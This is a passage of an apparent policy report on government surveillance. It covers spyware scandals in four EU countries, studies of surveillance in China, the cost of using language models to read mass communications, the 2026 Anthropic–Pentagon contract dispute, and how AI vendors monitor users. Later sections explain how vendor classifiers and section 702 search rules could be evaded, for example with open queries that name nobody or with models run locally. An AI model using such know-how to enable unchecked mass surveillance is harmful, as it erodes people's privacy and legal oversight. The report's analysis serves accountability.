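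WarrInt is a prototype meant to survive this treatment and show a company's staff which part of an order may have changed. It caught every attempted forgery in tests on real and altered documents. But each of the 94 federal court districts chooses its own technology, so even a good system would spread slowly. Many districts have recently begun to require sealed documents on paper because they worry about the security of the courts' computers.

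### What cryptography cannot check

A proof that a request matches an order doesn't show that the judge should have approved the order. *WarrInt* does not count officers who mislead a judge among the threats it tries to stop. Kroll, Felten and Boneh's system would preserve the evidence of an unjustified order, but somebody would still have to challenge the order. The target usually doesn't know about it, and Judge Smith observed that companies tend to find it cheaper to cooperate. In a comment on Kroll, Felten and Boneh's announcement, the free software campaigner Richard Stallman wrote that once a government treats a journalist's source as a criminal, it has grounds for a warrant, and the system will carry it out.

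The rules may also be secret. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed that agencies prove they are following a secret court ruling without publishing it. The public could then know that officials were obeying the ruling, but not whether the ruling permitted abuse.

Cryptography also cannot detect surveillance that nobody enters into the system. Frankle and colleagues suggest using their design for the secret FISA court, which has complained that it can't independently check whether agencies obey its orders. If the court had demanded proof of approval for every number on the NSA's alert list, the agency could not have supplied it for most of them. But the FBI did not count using its filter tool as a search, so it would probably not have posted anything when agents used the tool.

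An agency and a company that collude could also omit their entries or post matching false ones. Frankle and colleagues concede that technology can't prevent this. They rely on judges to ask for the ledger entries when prosecutors use the data at trial, but much of the data that intelligence agencies collect is never used in court.

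## The same tools in different countries

A phone company can challenge a wiretap order it believes to be illegal, but spyware lets a government listen without the company's help. NSO Group's Pegasus enters a phone through a flaw in the phone's software, copies messages and files, and can switch on the microphone and camera. NSO sold it in at least 14 EU countries, according to the European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023). These countries got much the same product, so differences in how they used it should come mostly from their laws, overseers and politics.

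Spyware also weakens an ordinary warrant. A 30-day wiretap order limits the police to conversations held during those 30 days, but Pegasus can copy messages the target wrote years earlier.

### What the European Parliament could find out

The European Parliament opened its inquiry in March 2022, after journalists obtained a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus customers may have targeted. It found illegitimate use of spyware in at least Poland, Hungary, Greece and Spain. Governments told it very little, and members admitted after a year that they had no conclusive evidence, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Portfolio.hu's *Újabb Pegasus-botrány robbant ki* (2026) reported that someone used Pegasus to hack a Greek member's phone during the member's time on the inquiry committee.

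Party loyalty may have affected the findings. Agence Europe wrote that some sources expected the center-right group to abstain on Greece and the Socialists on Spain, where their member parties governed. The ruling parties of Poland and Hungary belonged to neither group. That may partly explain why the Parliament condemned those two countries but only expressed "concern" about the others, though there was also stronger evidence that Poland and Hungary had dismantled independent oversight.

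| Country | What the law required | Who approved the targeting | Were the courts independent? | How the abuse came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | A court order | Judges, who saw only what the services and prosecutors submitted | Under heavy government pressure | Researchers examined victims' phones in 2021 |
| Hungary | The justice minister's approval in national security cases | The justice ministry | Judges had no role in these approvals | Journalists investigated the leaked list in 2021 |
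| Spain | An order from a Supreme Court judge | That judge, for 18 people; unknown for the rest | Yes | Researchers examined phones in 2022 |
| Greece | A prosecutor's order for an ordinary tap; spyware was illegal | A prosecutor for the taps; no official admits approving spyware | Largely, though prosecutors have cleared the state | A journalist and a politician had their phones checked in 2022 |

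### Poland: approval without information

The Law and Justice party (PiS), which governed Poland from 2015 to 2023, insists that courts approved every use of Pegasus, Notes from Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026) reports. Even if they did, their approval may have been a weak check. According to the European Parliament's *Draft report of the Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2022), judges often received only a summary, which sometimes left out the target's name and the method of surveillance. A judge could therefore have approved the use of spyware against an opposition politician without knowing who the target was or that spyware would be used.

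PiS had weakened other checks too. It took the chair of the parliamentary committee on the secret services, a post that traditionally went to the opposition. In 2016 it changed the law so that courts could accept evidence that officials had gathered illegally. American agents, by contrast, had a reason to seek a warrant after 1968 because they could lose a case without one.

Krzysztof Brejza ran the campaign of Poland's main opposition party in the 2019 election. Operators attacked his phone with Pegasus 33 times between April and October 2019, and state television, which the governing parties largely controlled, broadcast material from the phone. In 2024, after Law and Justice (PiS) lost power, the new prosecutor general published the number of people targeted each year.

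| Year | People targeted with Pegasus in Poland |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 |
| 2018 | 100 |
| 2019 | 140 |
| 2020 | 161 |
| 2021 | 162 |
| 2022 | 9 |

Many of these 578 people were probably ordinary criminal suspects, so the table doesn't measure abuse. But it does show a fall of 94 percent in 2022, when PiS was still in power and the statutes had not changed. NSO had ended its contracts with two EU countries, and the Parliament's report says people generally assume that these were Poland and Hungary. The publicity about the hacked phones in December 2021 may also have made officials more careful.

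The Polish agency that ran Pegasus did not fully control it. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports that NSO kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones. The agency also lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts, so neither it nor an honest Polish auditor could have fully verified how the system worked.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Poland's surveillance laws violated the right to private life. Two years later, prosecutors had nine suspects and had given 44 people the legal status of victims, according to *Pegasus scandal in Poland* (Monroy, 2026). A parliamentary inquiry has sent prosecutors 11 more notifications of suspected crimes. Wojciech Klicki of Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, argues in naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?* that the inquiry should also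 lead to changes in the law.

### Hungary: a permissive law, and claims that officials broke it

Hungary's law required much less than Poland's. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2016 that a minister's approval was not enough protection against secret surveillance, but the government kept the system. Hungary's data protection authority later examined about 100 cases and found the use of Pegasus lawful, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Pegasus Spyware Report Everything was Legal* (2022). As of November 2025, Hungary had not held any person or authority responsible for the attacks on journalists, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists and its partners (CPJ 2025).

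Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Prime Minister Viktor Orbán in April 2026. On December 4, Magyar presented the results of an internal review. He said the main domestic intelligence agency had watched Tisza politicians, people who registered for the party's demonstrations, and his own family without legal grounds, according to Enikos' *Ουγγαρία* (2026). ta3's *Magyar odkryl podozrenia zo zneužívania tajných služieb počas Orbána* (2026) reported that the review identified 40 cases that may have legal consequences.

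Magyar is both an alleged victim and Orbán's chief rival. Parliament has yet to decide whether to declassify parts of the report, so outsiders can't yet check the cases or tell how many involved spyware. If Magyar is right, though, the agency failed to meet even the law's minimal requirements.

### Spain and Greece: abuse despite independent courts

In April 2022, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that at least 65 people linked to the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with Pegasus or similar spyware. The director of Spain's intelligence service told a closed parliamentary committee that a Supreme Court judge had approved surveillance of 18 of them, but nobody has officially explained the targeting of the other 47.

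One of the 18 was Pere Aragonès, then Catalonia's vice president. Documents declassified in 2024 show that the service accused him of secretly coordinating groups that organized street protests and roadblocks, which he denied. Watching him may have been legitimate if the accusation was sincere and well founded. But if it was a pretext, an independent judge approved political surveillance. American judges might have done the same without the Church Committee finding out.

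The Greek government has never admitted using spyware, but its intelligence service wiretapped Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Nikos Androulakis, the leader of a center-left party. Both men also received links to Predator, Intellexa's competitor to Pegasus. This version of Predator worked only if the target clicked the link. Only Koukakis did, and the spyware infected his phone. The need for a click was a weak technical limit, but many Pegasus attacks require no action by the target at all.

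In 2020 Koukakis asked the Greek communications privacy regulator, which had fined Vodafone after the Athens affair, whether the state was listening to him. The next year parliament barred the regulator from telling people about taps made for national security. Greece's highest administrative court ruled in 2024 that the ban was unconstitutional. But in July 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no state involvement in the use of Predator, although the intelligence service had tapped more than two dozen of the people targeted with it.

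Courts have treated Intellexa more harshly than officials. A Greek court sentenced its founder, Tal Dilian, to prison, and eight victims are now suing the company and people linked to it for €1 million each (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026). The victims' lawyer says Dilian told an Israeli court that he had sold the spyware to Greek state authorities. Even so, the Supreme Court prosecutor's office shelved another complaint, from an intelligence official, in November 2026 (Κοντοπούλου, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026).

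### Elections open the files

Polish and Hungarian officials began to investigate seriously only after the governing party lost an election. In Greece, the prime minister from the time of the scandal was still in office in July 2026, and prosecutors have cleared the state. The political view fits these cases well as an explanation of who gets investigated.

The countries are also hard to compare because the available evidence depends partly on whether the opposition later won power. Poland has a count of targets, a list of suspects and a parliamentary report because PiS's opponents won. Greece might look just as bad if its opposition could read the intelligence service's files. New governments also have a motive to exaggerate what their predecessors did, especially when the new prime minister was a target, as Hungary's Péter Magyar and Poland's Donald Tusk both say they were.

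### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Comparing places within one country can avoid some of these problems. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government purchases. Local governments bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

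To find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually encourages protest was followed by less unrest than elsewhere. This suggests that the technology discouraged people from protesting, though Beraja and colleagues say they could not estimate its effect directly. The areas may also have differed in other ways, such as wealth, which the researchers tried to take into account. The researchers also found that companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it.

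However, unrest can fall because police arrest violent rioters or because peaceful critics stay at home, so it doesn't measure abuse. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) measured something closer to abuse. Xu argues that a dictator who can't tell loyal citizens from opponents has to use schools, clinics and other public services to keep everyone content. Digital surveillance identifies the opponents, so the government can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

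To test this, Xu used a method called difference-in-differences to compare Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. As an invented example, suppose that arrests of activists rose from two to five a year in counties with a new system, and from two to three in counties without one. The estimated effect of the system would be the extra two arrests, assuming that arrests would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. Xu found that surveillance increased arrests of political activists and spending on public security, and reduced the provision of public services. The main weakness is that officials may have installed the systems first where they expected trouble, and arrests might have risen there anyway.

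### Counting tools across countries

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) found that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The share was 51 percent among advanced democracies and 37 percent among closed autocracies, probably because democracies are richer. The 2022 edition of the paper's index found AI surveillance in at least 97 of 179 countries.

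Spyware shows the opposite pattern. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) found that 44 autocracies and 30 democracies had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. The world has about 90 of each, so roughly half of the autocracies and a third of the democracies had bought these tools. The true gap may be wider, since journalists and auditors can uncover purchases more easily in a democracy.

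Both counts record only who has a tool, so a city that uses facial recognition under a strict warrant rule is counted the same as one that uses it to find protesters.

### Does power explain more than law or design?

The four spyware cases seem to be evidence against the view that statutes prevent abuse. Poland and Spain required a judge's order, Hungary required only a minister's approval, and Greece prohibited spyware, yet each had a scandal. In all four, the known targets included opponents or critics of people in power, as the political view predicts. The Chinese purchases after unrest also fit that view's prediction that governments find money for surveillance when they feel threatened.

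But the four countries are a misleading sample, because the Parliament singled them out for their scandals. At least 11 other EU countries bought Pegasus, and a fair test would require knowing whether they avoided similar abuse and, if so, why. Most have never confirmed the purchase, though Germany is a partial exception. Its federal police bought a modified version in which, according to press reports from 2021, NSO had disabled some functions to comply with German constitutional rulings. No political misuse of it is known, but Germany also has strong courts and a free press, so the modifications are not the only possible explanation.

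Politics also does not easily explain the changes over time. PiS had the same power in 2022 as in 2021, but targeted 153 fewer people with Pegasus. In Xu's study, the Communist Party ruled every county, yet arrests rose more where officials had better surveillance. Politics seems to best predict whom a government wants to watch and whether anyone later investigates. The available technology has a large effect on how many people the government can watch. Law matters least in these cases, though that conclusion could change if researchers knew more about the governments that bought spyware and didn't misuse it.

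### Measuring law and design together

No published comparison of countries appears to measure legal and technical limits together. The Digital Society Project, a survey of experts on each country, rates privacy laws and government monitoring of social media. The survey does not cover how long a system keeps data, who can search that data or whether the system logs searches.

One reason for the gap is that there are too few cases. If law, oversight and design can each be strong or weak, there are eight combinations, so even 14 Pegasus customers would provide fewer than two countries for each on average. Adding whether the government faces a serious political threat makes 16 combinations, more than there are customers. A difference between two countries could then have many explanations, as with the wartime population registers.

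Repressive governments also buy more surveillance tools, so a simple comparison would make the tools appear to cause repression that came before them. A later trade study by Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. Researchers therefore need to study changes in access that governments did not choose. For example, when Apple fixes the flaw that Pegasus uses, every NSO customer loses access to updated phones at about the same time, whatever its country's laws. If targeting then fell equally in countries with strong and weak laws, design would matter more than law. If it fell mainly where laws were weak, that would suggest that strong laws had already prevented much of the targeting.

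To measure abuse, researchers would need a count that doesn't depend on scandals. They could examine the phones of a random sample of politicians, journalists and activists in every country, including those where nobody has complained. They would also have to measure how officials apply the law, since on paper Poland's judges controlled every use of Pegasus. For instance, they could measure how often judges refuse requests and how much they know about the target when they decide.

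## Monitoring by AI: costs, contracts and the disputes of 2026

Spyware can copy years of messages from a phone, but until recently somebody at the agency still had to read them. AI models can now do most of that work, usually in these steps:

1. Software turns recorded calls into text and translates foreign languages.
2. A large language model reads the text with an instruction, such as "list everyone who mentions Saturday's march", and returns names, places and a short summary.
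3. Other software links the results to records such as addresses, purchases and plate sightings.
4. An analyst asks questions in ordinary language, and the model searches the linked records and writes an answer.

During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 human agents to infiltrate protest groups and keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Just Security article by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center. That is about 67 files per agent.

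### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Suppose an agency already holds everything that a million people write to each other, and wants to read all of it every day. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each person writes 1,000 words a day in English.
- Models read text in fragments called tokens, about four for every three words. With a short instruction added, that makes 1,500 tokens per person.
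- The model replies with 100 tokens, enough for a risk score and a brief summary.
- A cheap model costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, Google's list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in late 2025. A stronger model costs $5 and $25, which Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time.
- A human reads 250 words a minute and costs $50 an hour, Bankston and Soltani's 2014 figure for an FBI agent.

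For the cheap model, the million people and the price per million tokens cancel out, so the daily cost is

1,500 × $0.10 + 100 × $0.40 = $190

| Reader | Work per day | Cost per day | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66,667 hours, or 8,333 people on eight-hour shifts | $3.33 million | $1,217 |
| Stronger model | 1.6 billion tokens | $10,000 | $3.65 |
| Cheap model | 1.6 billion tokens | $190 | $0.07 |

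The cheaper model costs about 17,500 times less than the human readers, and the stronger one 333 times less. Both drops in cost far exceed Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold.

The estimate leaves out engineers, storage and secure computers for classified data. It also leaves out the cost of getting the messages, which may still take a court order or a company's help. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling for years, so late-2025 prices probably overstate the cost of the reading itself. But even if the true cost were 100 times higher, reading everyone's messages with the cheap model would cost the agency $19,000 a day.

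The cost of transcribing speech is no longer much of an obstacle either. OpenAI charged $0.006 a minute when it began selling its Whisper transcription service in 2023, so transcribing an eight-hour shift on a phone line would cost less than $3. The two agents the FBI once assigned to each shift would cost $800 at the same $50 an hour each.

Checking the model's answers is harder to automate. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning something violent, and the model flags 90 of them along with one in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,090 people, and 92 percent of them will be harmless. If reviewers spend four minutes reading each flagged person's messages, the checking takes 73 hours of work a day and costs about $3,600, 19 times as much as the cheap model. An agency with a tight budget would be tempted to skip this check, even though it protects innocent people.

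Patel doubts that analysts would overrule the model often enough even if they did check. An analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one, and a person on a watchlist has little chance of getting off it.

### The commercial data gap

Many phone apps send their users' locations to data brokers, which sell the information. Federal agencies argue that *Chatrie* and the Supreme Court's earlier ruling on phone locations cover only data that the government forces a company to produce. The agencies buy records from brokers without a warrant, court order or subpoena.

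Just Security lists several military purchases of commercial data. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received location data from phones inside the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes people's browsing history. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much.

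The best argument for these purchases is that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records, so it would be odd to forbid only American agencies from doing so. But agencies can put people on watchlists, which advertisers can't do. Brokers often sell location records under a device number instead of a name, but anyone who can see where a phone stays every night can soon work out whose it is.

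In 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending.

The intelligence agencies have had their own policy on commercial data since 2024. It calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data but does not classify location records as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" amount of Americans' information and which safeguards to apply. President Biden's separate rules on AI in national security also left agencies a lot of discretion, and President Trump rescinded them on June 5, 2026. The replacement requires AI use to respect Americans' privacy but leaves the details to a later framework.

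Agencies linked purchased data long before language models existed. Older tools such as Palantir's generally needed a detail shared by two datasets, such as a name or phone number. Language models can recognize people by what they write and how they write it. Patel cites research in which language models matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified people in interviews after researchers had removed the identifying details.

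An analyst can also start with an opinion and look for the people who hold it. Patel's examples include asking who in a dataset is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement or organize an anti-abortion rally. In the 1960s, the FBI needed informants and wiretaps to compile such lists.

### Searches that name nobody

Most protections for Americans whose messages end up in foreign intelligence databases apply only after collection, through "minimization" rules on how agencies keep, search and share the data. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that language models weaken these rules, and that agencies were already breaking the search rules.

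Minimization often means hiding a name, such as by calling an American "US person 1" in a report, but a model that recognizes people from context might identify the person. The rules on section 702 searches have a different weakness, since they apply when somebody searches for a particular American. An analyst who asks a model "Who is planning to block the pipeline?" has not named anyone, but the answer could be a list of Americans. An agency could argue that this is not a search, as the FBI did with its filter tool. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, examines how search engines built on language models fit into section 702.

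The intelligence agencies have interim guidance on when AI models fall under the privacy rules of Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence work outside FISA. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), buying a commercial model does not in itself trigger those rules, but training it further on information about Americans does. Feldman considers the guidance largely sound but notes that the promised six-monthly reviews have not produced a public revision. Training a model on personal information also makes that information harder to delete, because the model has no separate file on each person to erase.

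Patel also worries that an investigation might need only a slight foreign connection. The Trump administration has designated foreign groups, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe, as terrorist organizations. That could let agencies use foreign intelligence powers against Americans with only a distant link to those groups.

Defenders of section 702 reply that its safeguards work. Klein (2026), a former chair of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, told the Senate in January that improper searches had fallen substantially since the 2024 reforms, and opposed requiring a court order for the FBI's searches. The compliance figures support his claim of a decline, but they come from audits of searches that agents had run and recorded. They aren't evidence of how the rules would work when a model reads the whole database to answer one question.

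Some former officials take a middle position in Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*. They call section 702 indispensable but want Congress to consider it together with the government's other surveillance powers. That makes sense because a model can combine purchased data with intercepted messages, even though different rules govern each.

### The demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance became public in February 2026, but the dispute began months earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute.

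American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Department of War allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. The government version scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

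In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

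Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. But on March 4 his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

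### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its contract lets the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the deal protects Americans better than Anthropic's contract did, because it relies on more than terms of use:

- The models run only in the cloud, on a system where OpenAI operates its own safety software.
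- That software includes classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI can update them.
- OpenAI employees with security clearances help the government use the models and monitor their safety.
- If the government breaks the contract, OpenAI can end it.

On March 2, OpenAI announced additional terms under which its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including deliberate tracking with purchased data. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models.

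OpenAI is right that this gives it more control than Anthropic had. A company that runs classifiers on the department's requests has some chance of noticing a forbidden use, and Anthropic had almost none. Naming purchased data also addressed the gap Amodei had complained about.

The safeguards are weaker than they look, though. Cloud deployment makes it harder to put a model inside a weapon but does little to prevent surveillance, which analysts can easily carry out in a data center. If an analyst asks a model to summarize 10,000 location records, a classifier might not be able to detect whether they belong to Americans or how the department got them. The contract also bans only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. The government describes its collection of Americans' messages under section 702 as incidental, so it could argue that analyzing them with AI is incidental too.

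OpenAI says a change in the law would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to surveillance laws as they stood when the parties signed. But in the clauses OpenAI has published, only a directive on autonomous weapons has a date that fixes which version applies. The clauses cite the surveillance statutes only by name, and the additional terms refer simply to "applicable laws".

Outsiders can't check any of this because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract, the work is classified, and the cleared employees can't tell the public what they see. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, but it earns money from the contract. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". He isn't neutral either, since he runs a competitor that had just lost the department's business.

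By May the Pentagon had reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Its chief technology officer said no further restriction was needed, because the law and Pentagon policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replies that whether they do depends on what counts as surveillance, since the Pentagon doesn't count its data purchases.

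### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to the models once the military had installed them.

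The government's remaining argument was that officials could not trust the company or see inside its models. Government lawyers called the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them like ordinary hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin answered that the same was true of other companies' models.

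The argument did better in Washington. Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

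Neither case is over. The government appealed Lin's March order, and the appeal was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Her August ruling remained in effect after the Washington decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor.

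These lawsuits are about the government's treatment of Anthropic, so they won't settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze Americans' data. Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin also did not decide whether a company's limits on how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs an AI company. If Anthropic may forbid a lawful use because it disapproves, another company could forbid intelligence work that most Americans support, or change its terms halfway through a war. Michael said Anthropic's executives had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such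 a call. A vague term like "mass surveillance" also leaves officials unsure what they may do.

Anthropic replies that it was describing the limits of its own product. Amodei told the department that the proposed restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic never claimed the department had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor.

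The democratic argument is strongest when Congress has debated a practice and allowed it. Congress hasn't really done that with data purchases. One chamber voted to restrict them, the other did nothing, and the agencies carried on under their own reading of Supreme Court rulings. An elected president oversees those agencies, but voters can't judge a policy whose scale the Pentagon keeps secret. Still, a company has no special authority to fill a gap in the law, and one vendor's refusal achieves little once eight others have signed.

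Congress could protect companies that refuse the Pentagon's contract terms. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes language in a defense bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from labeling an American company a supply chain risk because it declined such terms. The language would not limit what the Pentagon does with other vendors' models.

### How AI companies monitor their own users

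AI companies also watch for misuse by the public. They can't easily lock themselves out of conversations as Apple did with its encrypted backups, because a model has to read a message to answer it. (Apple has tried to come close. It designed its Private Cloud Compute system, introduced in 2024, to process AI requests without storing them or letting its staff see them.)

Classifiers usually do the first check. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Employees may read flagged conversations and close the account. In August 2025 OpenAI said that if a ChatGPT user seems to be planning to hurt others, trained reviewers read the conversation and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said at the time that it did not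 report people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

American law determines some of what reaches the police. Federal law requires a company that finds apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but doesn't require the company to look for it. OpenAI sent 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. It had gained many users and added ways for them to upload images, so the 79-fold increase doesn't measure how much more likely people had become to abuse the service.

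For other crimes, police generally need a warrant to get the contents of conversations. But federal law lets communications companies disclose them without one in an emergency that threatens someone's life. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by a company acting for its own reasons. An AI company can therefore scan millions of conversations and alert the police, who would need a warrant to scan them. If officials ordered the scanning, a court might treat the company as their agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

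AI companies mostly set their own threshold for reporting users to the police, and they can change it after a tragedy. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered alerting the police but decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold. After Canadian ministers criticized the decision, OpenAI promised to refer more cases. A lower threshold may well save lives, but it will also lead police to more people who were writing fiction or venting, and outsiders have no good way to count those cases.

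Deleting a conversation doesn't always remove it. Under its 2025 consumer policy, Anthropic erased deleted chats within 30 days, but it could keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years and their risk scores for up to seven. OpenAI also normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a judge ordered it to preserve them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*. The order covered new chats until late September and affected millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

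### Who could remove each limit, and who would notice

Current proposals for limiting AI monitoring combine legal rules, company policies and technical measures. The table compares who could remove or get around them.

| Limit | Who could remove or avoid it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Statute against buying data | Congress, by repeal; government lawyers, by interpreting it narrowly | The public, if Congress repeals it; perhaps nobody outside, if the interpretation is secret |
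| Warrant for searches | Congress; an agency that decides a model's reading is not a search | The secret court, if someone reports it |
| Vendor's terms | The vendor; an agency that switches to another vendor | The vendor, if it can see how the agency uses the model |
| Vendor's classifiers | The vendor; an agency that runs a model on its own computers | The vendor's cleared staff |
| Audit logs | The system's administrators; leaders who dismiss the auditors | An auditor with an independent copy |
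| Deletion | Whoever sets the retention period; a judge; anyone who copies the data first | An inspector with access to the servers |

A statute's main advantage over a contract is that a single official cannot easily repeal it quietly, but its meaning can still change in secret. Guariglia (2026) warned in June testimony that AI is being added to a surveillance system whose legal interpretations are mostly classified. A ban on buying location data would need to define the data carefully, or an agency might buy, instead of the records, a model's conclusions about where people had been.

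The proposal to require warrants for section 702 searches has the most organized support. Goitein (2026), also of the Brennan Center, urged Congress to use the expiry date to reverse a wider drift toward warrantless surveillance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* argues that a warrant requirement would not break the program. For AI searches, lawmakers would also have to decide what triggers the requirement. If typing an American's name triggered it, an analyst could avoid it by asking a model an open question that names no one. If any answer identifying an American triggered it, an analyst might not know a warrant was needed until the answer appeared.

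Vendor terms and classifiers apply only while the agency uses that vendor's service. Anyone can download some capable models, and an agency that runs one itself can remove its safeguards without telling the developer. It wouldn't need the best model for a simple task such as sorting messages. Classifiers also require the vendor to process sensitive government requests, which gives spies another place to look for those requests.

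Logs could be more useful with AI than they were with license plate readers. An officer can type "la la la la" as the reason for a plate search, but a request to a language model usually has to describe what the user wants. An auditor could learn a lot from a log that stored the request, the records the model read and its answer. The log would also be sensitive, because it would contain private details about everyone in those records. And one question might lead a model to run thousands of searches, so auditors would probably need AI to read the logs.

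Deletion works however good the model is, as long as no copies remain. But a common reason for wanting AI is to find patterns in years of old records, which deletion would prevent. As models improve, agencies will have more reason to keep data that nobody can make sense of today.
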